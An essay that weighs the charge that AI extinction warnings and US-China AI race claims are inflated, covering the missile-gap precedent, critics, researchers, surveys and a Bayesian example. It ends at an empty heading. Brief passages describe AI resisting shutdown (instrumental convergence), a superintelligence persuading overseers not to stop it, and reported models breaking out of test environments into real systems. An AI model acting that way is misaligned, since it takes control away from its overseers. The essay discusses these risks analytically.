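# Replies to the charge that AI dangers and Chinese AI competition are exaggerated

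## What the critics mean by threat inflation

Critics say that people who gain from two warnings about artificial intelligence have exaggerated them. The extinction warning is that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, usually because people lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The China-race claim is that China is racing the United States for AI dominance and that losing would be disastrous. Defenders reply that many of the warnings come from outside the AI firms, that a speaker's motive does not make a claim false, and that China's state investment in AI and its military use of the technology are documented.

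Political scientists call the offense that the critics allege threat inflation, and the idea is older than the AI debate.

### The definition

The political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009) give a common definition in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume that grew out of the argument over how the Bush administration sold the invasion of Iraq. They define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a danger, in scope and urgency, than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

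That sentence sets three conditions. The speaker must belong to an elite, which covers a president or a general and, in the AI case, a chief executive or a large investor. The speaker must be trying to create concern, so a panic that spreads through the public unaided does not count. And the alarm must exceed what a disinterested analysis supports, meaning one by people who gain nothing from its conclusion. Speeches, contracts and lobbying records can establish who spoke and what they wanted, but to establish that the alarm is excessive, somebody has to estimate the threat itself and show that the speaker's version is larger.

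Profit is not one of the conditions for threat inflation, since a speaker with a fortune at stake can describe a danger accurately and one with no money at stake can exaggerate it. A financial interest matters because it makes exaggeration more likely and because it means the speaker's own estimate can't be the standard for judging whether the threat is inflated.

Threat inflation does not require lying either. A chapter on American defense politics from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a typical method, which is to present the worst case and leave out its probability. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches, with stories of skiers who died in the Canadian Rockies, misleads without lying. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calls sincere alarm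 "threat emphasis", but concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The head of an AI laboratory who sincerely overstates a danger is inflating it by Thrall and Cramer's definition but only emphasizing it by Rosenberg's.

According to the Cato Institute chapter, exaggeration can survive open debate because learning about threats is expensive. Few people can afford to find out where foreign missiles are, so most information comes from the government or from analysts close to it. The benefits of responding to a threat go to a few organizations, which therefore have reason to argue hard for a response, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. Leading AI laboratories have a similar advantage over outsiders because they can study their own models before anyone else sees them.

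### The missile gap

The textbook case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that missiles were rolling off the line like sausages, and American estimates of Soviet missile numbers climbed quickly.

| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
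|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, August 1958 | 100 some time in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1959 | as many as 1,500 by 1963, against 130 American |
| Air Force representatives, January 1960 | possibly more than 800 by 1963 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | no more than 25 |
| Count from satellite photographs | 10 in operation, against 57 American |

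The satellite count dates from the start of the 1960s, so it is better compared with the 1958 estimate than with the forecasts for 1963. The 1958 estimate allowed for perhaps 500 missiles at a time when the Soviet Union had about ten. Another count puts the true figure at four, including prototypes.

Senator John F. Kennedy took up the missile gap in 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that suggested otherwise, but he kept quiet to protect the secret flights. The Cato Institute notes in a history of threat inflation that the gap was actually in America's favor. Kennedy still raised missile spending once he was in office, and Moscow responded with its own rapid buildup.

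The Soviet missiles were real, but the United States was not behind. A skeptic in 1959 could have correctly identified the motives of everyone who promoted the missile gap, including the candidate who wanted an issue and the armed service that wanted a budget, without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had. That number came from satellite photographs. Sincerity was also a poor guide to whether the gap existed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, believed in it when he took office and changed his mind after going through the photographs himself. Even the CIA, whose estimates were well below the Air Force's, had guessed too high.

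### The case against extinction warnings

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made one of the best-known early versions of this charge. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton publicly rejected this explanation. Ng was describing regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that should restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Licenses, audits and safety tests cost roughly the same for large and small developers, so a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford them, but a start-up or a volunteer project may not be able to.

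Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, focuses instead on distraction. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research whenever science turned against them. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, openly warn of a future catastrophe, which draws attention away from harms that people can already document, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the disasters its reactors might cause.

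The evidence is mostly a sequence of dates. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Some months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The order of events fits the charge, but it does not show that talk of extinction led to the push to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril considers it less likely that chief executives planned the strategy in a secret meeting than that a group of firms noticed what worked.

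Ng and Kayser-Bril also disagree about what the firms want. Ng thinks they want fear to bring heavy regulation that crushes small rivals, while Kayser-Bril thinks they want it to bring light regulation that spares everyone. The two views are easiest to reconcile if the firms actually prefer rules about systems that do not exist yet, which place little burden on them today and let the people who claim to understand the danger do the drafting. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar argument, that governments convene task forces on frontier AI and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems while protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance still depend on laws that are no longer adequate.

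Extinction warnings may also sell the product. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), published in *Fortune* the next month, replied that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars, and companies at that price need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A technology that can end civilization can presumably also handle ordinary business tasks. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes a related pitch to investors, in which developers keep asserting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people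 at most mental work, is months or weeks away.

Serazio's version is the hardest to refute, partly because it claims the least. He writes that the warnings work as a pitch, "intentional or not", so his version doesn't require the effort in Thrall and Cramer's definition. He also grants that the risks can be real, so it doesn't require the concern to be excessive. That leaves a point about incentives, which is that no one in the industry loses sales by sounding frightened.

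The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes the AI companies' own conduct. He wrote *Dear AI Companies* after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its best-selling pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, the only moral course is to stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and concludes that it is indefensible in either case.

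This is a strong argument about character. To support a charge of inflation, it would also have to show that the firms don't believe the warning because they keep building, and that the warning is overblown because they don't believe it. Newport does address the size of the danger when he says, as a computer scientist, that one can build useful, even revolutionary, products on generative AI without moving toward existential harm, but his essay gives no argument for this claim.

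### The case against the China-race claim

In Newport's parable, Ford's excuse is that someone less careful would build the thing anyway. In the usual Washington version of this argument, the less careful party is China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War".

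Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that message to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued in Senate testimony that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the US to fall behind Chinese competitors.

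Military suppliers used the argument to ask for money. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million defense deal in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive has said that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This does not prove that the spending was unwise.

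Other companies cited competition with China to resist regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and linked every proposal to China, including one to roll back copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute found industry groups making the same argument against antitrust enforcement and data privacy rules. Legislators used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said at a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

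The claim can also support opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten export controls on advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

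For evidence about the threat itself, rather than about the people describing it, the critics rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world through AI started out as a "fiction" and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the passage at length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The strong form of the story circulates almost entirely in the West, he writes, and many of its promoters stand to gain from it through investment, looser rules or influence. The race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them American.

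His claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke accept that AI competition and rivalry between the two countries are inevitable for now, but deny that Beijing is racing toward AGI. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's priority is to spread AI through the economy. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the state has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious national push would require. This argument does not cover purchases by the People's Liberation Army.

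The charge that Chinese AI competition is exaggerated is the better supported of the two, because the critics have something like a missile count. Published plans and visible data centers are good evidence of what a government is doing in the open, but they are weaker evidence about a secret program, and weaker still about what Beijing will want in three years. The sources also overlap, since Transformer based its history largely on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. In its favor, Transformer does not spare its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It discloses that the funder paid for some of the think tanks that helped build the Biden administration's China policy.

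### Where the camps cross

Some critics who think the AI race with China is exaggerated still take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that superintelligence could escape control and endanger human survival. They distrust talk of a race for that reason, because it would push both countries to cut corners on safety. They write that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. In their view, some promoters of the race story probably believe it, while others "may be deliberately inflating" the threat. They compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in confrontation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and worries that a false story about a race could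 start a real one.

The reverse view, that Chinese competition is a serious threat but AI's dangers are exaggerated, is common in and around the Trump administration. The administration's 2025 AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For officials who think this way, winning the race means that the world runs on American chips and software. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation.

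Some people warn about both AI dangers and Chinese competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10 and 25 percent, as cited by Amadori and colleagues. In May 2026 his company published a paper that urged Washington to close loopholes in its chip controls and so secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The paper links the two fears. Anthropic believes a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* (2026). The AI Now Institute, by contrast, treats both the promise of AGI and the race with China as arguments that serve the industry.

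Warnings about AI's dangers and warnings about Chinese competition can work against each other. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scholars on the "existential threat" from AI, and allies of the American technology industry attacked him for it, as *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) recounts. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, claimed that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

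## Warnings from people outside the AI firms

Defenders of the extinction warning argue that AI companies did not invent it to sell their products, because two of its best-known proponents have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google before he began to campaign, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, stayed in academia. Defenders add that the worry is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that many ordinary AI researchers share some of it.

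### Hinton's answer to Ng

Hinton gave the best-known version of this reply in response to Andrew Ng's charge that large firms were stoking fear to hold off open-source rivals. VentureBeat reported the charge as an accusation of "lying" about some AI risks, although Ng's quoted words were milder. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes Hinton's answer on X. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy" and offered "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat".

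Hinton had given much the same reason when he left, in May 2023. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as Narayan reported in *‘Computers can outsmart us’*. He also said that Google had "acted very responsibly" and denied that he had quit to criticize it. His forecast had changed. He used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he told Lazarus, in an interview for *The Spectator*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to human survival. Then he found that a Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which shocked him.

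Hinton's departure is good evidence that he is not protecting Google's market share. Ng's claim could still be true, because a company can spread a fear that somebody else sincerely holds. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code. LeCun thought that some of the executives were themselves "genuinely worried" about extinction, but that they were mistaken.

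At least one of Hinton and Bengio's demands would not have favored the large firms. A few days before the exchange, they and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Unlike a license fee, this requirement would burden start-ups and large firms in proportion to their budgets, so the largest laboratories would pay the most.

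### Bengio's position

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In a Bloomberg interview, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), he said he stayed in academia because he put the mission ahead of money.

His alarm grew after the release of ChatGPT. In an October 2023 opinion piece for *The Globe and Mail*, he wrote that his "apprehension steadily grew" over the previous year as language models improved, and that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson.

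He now traces the danger to the way companies train AI. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued that current systems learn to please people rather than be honest, and that they pick up implicit goals during training. His alternative, Scientist AI, would model what is true and report its uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. By January 2026 his research had raised his optimism "by a big margin", according to Fortune (2026).

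Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence by experts from many countries. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he leaves those to policymakers and keeps his own opinions separate from his role as chair, so the report should not be counted as a second endorsement of his personal view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 20 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for Hinton and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. People who give such figures do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe.

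### A worry older than the firms

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction a corporate publicity stunt. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he said the concerns "go back decades" and that he had been in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

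Warnings about AI were published decades before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design even more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still starts its discussion of self-improving AI from this argument. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

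In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, so Amodei's concern, at least, came before the company. Ten years later Christiano was among those who backed an Anthropic researcher's extinction warning, and he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. But this history also makes it harder to separate insiders from outsiders, because they write papers together and move between universities, nonprofits and firms.

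Companies can still use an old idea. In 2023, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and complained that large technology companies were exploiting it to promote their products.

### What AI researchers think

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The list includes only people who agreed, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

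Surveys are a better guide, and the two largest seem at first to contradict each other. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, and Grace defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A team at University College London ran the 2024 survey, which O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

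| | Survey of 2023 | Survey of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000, from six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI papers |
| Answers | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Question | the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | median 5 percent, mean 16.2 percent | 3.4 percent named existential risk |

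The 2023 figures come from the version of the question that 1,321 people answered, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Other versions gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. On a related question about extremely bad outcomes, the median had been the same in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

Both results can be true, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at one in twenty, an alarming figure, and still worry most about misinformation. No single answer was common in the 2024 survey. The top answer, malicious use, drew 10.6 percent, and the team counted "alignment and control", at 4 percent, separately from existential risk. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the impression that the profession is preoccupied with extinction. Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or at least balance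 its risks.

Researchers who worked in firms were also more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI. The question covered every kind of risk, but if the industry were the source of the fear, one would expect its researchers to be less likely to agree.

Both samples may be unrepresentative. The London team's 7.6 percent matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the answers it analyzed came from only 4.3 percent of the people it invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She adds that the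 median was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People already committed to worrying about AI therefore probably did not produce the result, but estimates from people who have barely thought about the question are weak evidence.

More recent surveys mostly find concern, though they ask about different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Many of the experts were therefore judging the case for extinction risk without knowing one of its central arguments. MIT Sloan describes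 a study in which 272 international experts rated catastrophic risks from AI, including deliberate misuse, far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a view about policy and could rest on several different fears.

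O'Donovan and colleagues report, however, that 76 percent of the 475 members in an AAAI survey thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The members answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and a different method could still produce AGI.

Some of the concern comes from outside computer science. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

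### Eminent researchers who disagree

If Bengio deserves a hearing because he is independent, so do independent researchers who think he is wrong. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Three of the four are academics at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the other is a vice president at Google.

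They argue from biology that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that superior intelligence has not been the deciding factor. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligence that killed them would cut off its own supplies. Killing people could make sense only once mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation all ran without human labor. Each step toward such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

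This argument works only if people stop at those checkpoints. Competing companies may automate each step because it is profitable, and a system cleverer than its overseers might persuade them not to stop it. Richards and colleagues consider manipulation and recommend better AI literacy and software tools, which seems a weak defense against a system assumed to be better than people at almost any mental task. But their conclusion is more modest than their title. They accept that extinction is possible and that some research on it is worthwhile, but deny that the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

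LeCun raised a different objection in 2023, saying that technology leaders wrongly believed superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would share all the characteristics of the language models of the time. Three years of rapid progress have weakened his point about timing more than his point about resemblance to those models.

None of these researchers is an expert on the future of society. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that many people who predict doom believe it, but argues that working in AI does not make them reliable forecasters. He points to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a Nobel laureate like Hinton, who has predicted that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Hinton says he badly misjudged the pace of his own field. Even Grace sees little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly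 reliable. Extinction would depend partly on how governments, armies and companies behaved, and deep-learning research gives nobody special knowledge of their behavior. The skeptics lack that knowledge too, so the shortage of qualified forecasters is a reason for wide uncertainty rather than for an estimate near zero.

### The academics' own interests

Professors can have interests at stake too. Hinton worked for Google for ten years from 2013, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). Bengio's LawZero takes money from the Gates Foundation and from two funders of work on existential risk, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. The Canadian government has also announced funding for LawZero, according to the Public Policy Forum. The Future of Life Institute also supported the survey of national security professionals.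 Researchers who warn of catastrophe can expect attention from parliaments, the press and these donors.

These interests are much smaller than a trillion-dollar stock-market listing, and alarm does not always serve them. When Bengio said he had become more optimistic, he made the danger sound more manageable, but he also made his own project sound more worth funding. The skeptics have interests too. LeCun worked for a company that released its models openly and stood to lose from restrictions on open source.

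AI firms did not invent the fear of extinction from AI. Turing and Good wrote before the firms existed, and Bengio formed his view while working at a university. The firms may still amplify that fear for their own purposes. Its origin also doesn't settle whether it is justified, and the independent researchers' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

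## Why a speaker's motive does not settle the question

Even if AI executives profit from frightening people, as critics charge, their warnings could still be true, because a motive for making a claim is not evidence about what the claim describes. This second reply is logically correct, but it helps less when the public has to take a company's word for something, as it often does with unreleased AI systems.

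### Rejecting a claim because of who makes it

Rejecting a claim because the speaker has an interest in its being believed is a mistake that philosophers call a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of studies by industrialists that find the pollution from their own factories to be within the law. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound, and the way to find out is to look at the measurements.

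Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to AI in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see some sense in cynicism about technology executives, and accept that an executive's incentives are a small clue to how far to trust that executive. But they argue that "if discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real", and that the same holds if it is unprofitable. They argue that anyone who wants to know how smart machines would behave has to ask questions about the machines, such as whether anybody can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

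The philosopher Hitchcock also supports the critics here. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he argues that people who allege bias seldom mean it as a disproof. One example is a slide by Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, which stated that almost all criticisms of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change in policy. When Hitchcock asked about it, Barker agreed that he had meant it as a warning to scrutinize those criticisms. Hitchcock considers that a legitimate point, which would be a mistake only if Barker had offered it as proof that the criticisms were wrong.

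By that standard, most critics of AI warnings avoid the fallacy. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real. Newport complains that companies would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings. This resembles a related fallacy, *tu quoque*, which rejects advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A neighbor who never exercises can still be right that exercise is good for you. But Newport mostly uses the inconsistency to judge the companies, which is fair. Someone would commit the fallacy by going on to conclude that AI is safe without estimating the danger, which a charge of threat inflation requires.

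### Arguments and testimony

Anyone can check an argument without knowing who made it. The instrumental convergence argument, that almost any AI would resist shutdown, is equally good whether a billionaire or a graduate student explains it. A listener who fully understands the reasoning learns little more from the speaker's credentials or wealth.

A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. When an executive says that an unreleased model has alarmed the staff, listeners can't examine the model, so they have to judge the executive's honesty, knowledge and interests.

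Most warnings mix claims that outsiders can check with claims that they can't. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* recounts how two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported their colleague Jacob Coxon's extinction warning in September 2026. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which outsiders cannot verify. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", alignment being the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. His claim is easier to test, because researchers elsewhere can look for such a plan in what Anthropic has published. Axios took the warnings seriously but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

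Few people fully understand the technical arguments. A reader who finds instrumental convergence plausible is still partly relying on experts to have noticed any hidden flaw in it. So a speaker's motive still matters somewhat when the argument is public, though far less than when the evidence is secret.

### A worked example

Probability theory can show how strongly a self-interested warning supports its claim. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree that depends on what the listener already believed and how closely the evidence bears on the claim. The useful measure here is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

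In this example with invented numbers, a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. An executive who gains from alarm would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 1.2 to 9, so the warning raises the chance that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

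| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who gains from alarm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | about 12 percent |
| Salesman who warns regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 percent |
| Witness with little to gain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | about 31 percent |

The salesman's warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so the figure stays at 10 percent. Seeing through a sales pitch is no reason to think the danger is smaller, though it can feel like one. A warning would be evidence of safety only if its ratio were below 1, meaning that the speaker was more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. This could happen if a company with a lethal product kept quiet for fear that the government would shut it down, while a company with a harmless one boasted about its power.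 But anyone who believes AI companies behave this way should be alarmed by the ones that say nothing.

The witness with a ratio of 4 is more persuasive, and more witnesses like that would raise the figure further if they reached their views independently. Their ratios could then be multiplied, so two would bring the figure to 64 percent and three to about 88 percent. But if the second came to believe in the danger by reading the first one's paper, the second warning adds little, and the figure stays close to 31 percent. Hinton, Bengio and many of the researchers in the surveys have read the same arguments, so it would be a mistake to count each as an independent witness. The same applies to skeptics who learned their skepticism from one another.

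Ordinary listeners seem to reason in roughly this way. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how attacks on a speaker changed people's beliefs and found people extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant. But no one can supply the true ratio for a particular AI executive, because estimating it would require knowing what the executive would have said if AI were safe.

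### Whether the motive fits the record

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed the public statements of the people running the largest technology companies and found that most of them played down the danger of AI. If fear of extinction sold AI, they would have reason to spread it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Elon Musk was the only current head of one of these companies who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

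Even Sam Altman's warnings about extinction faded as OpenAI grew, which would be surprising if he were using them to raise money. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Anyone Builds It points out that when he addressed Congress in May 2023, he instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction later that month, but by November he said he didn't think people were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction.

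The fight over SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on safety testing, also counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument, that large firms want safety rules in order to crush smaller rivals. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic was a partial exception. After winning amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A critic can answer that the firms want rules they have written themselves, which the episode doesn't rule out.

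A more serious limitation of Lovely's catalogue is that most of the executives in it ran companies that made their money from phones, advertising, cloud computing or chips. The critics' charge is mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose value depends on how powerful people expect AI to become, and the heads of both had warned of extinction. The catalogue is therefore good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but weaker evidence about those two firms.

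The record has also changed since 2024. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. A year later, Axios reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders were warning that AI was quickly entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase, and that the leading companies were practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

If Altman's reticence in 2024 counts against the marketing explanation, his alarm in 2026, ahead of a stock-market listing, must count somewhat in its favor. But the timing of his alarm would also make sense if the danger was growing. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

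### Coxon's resignation

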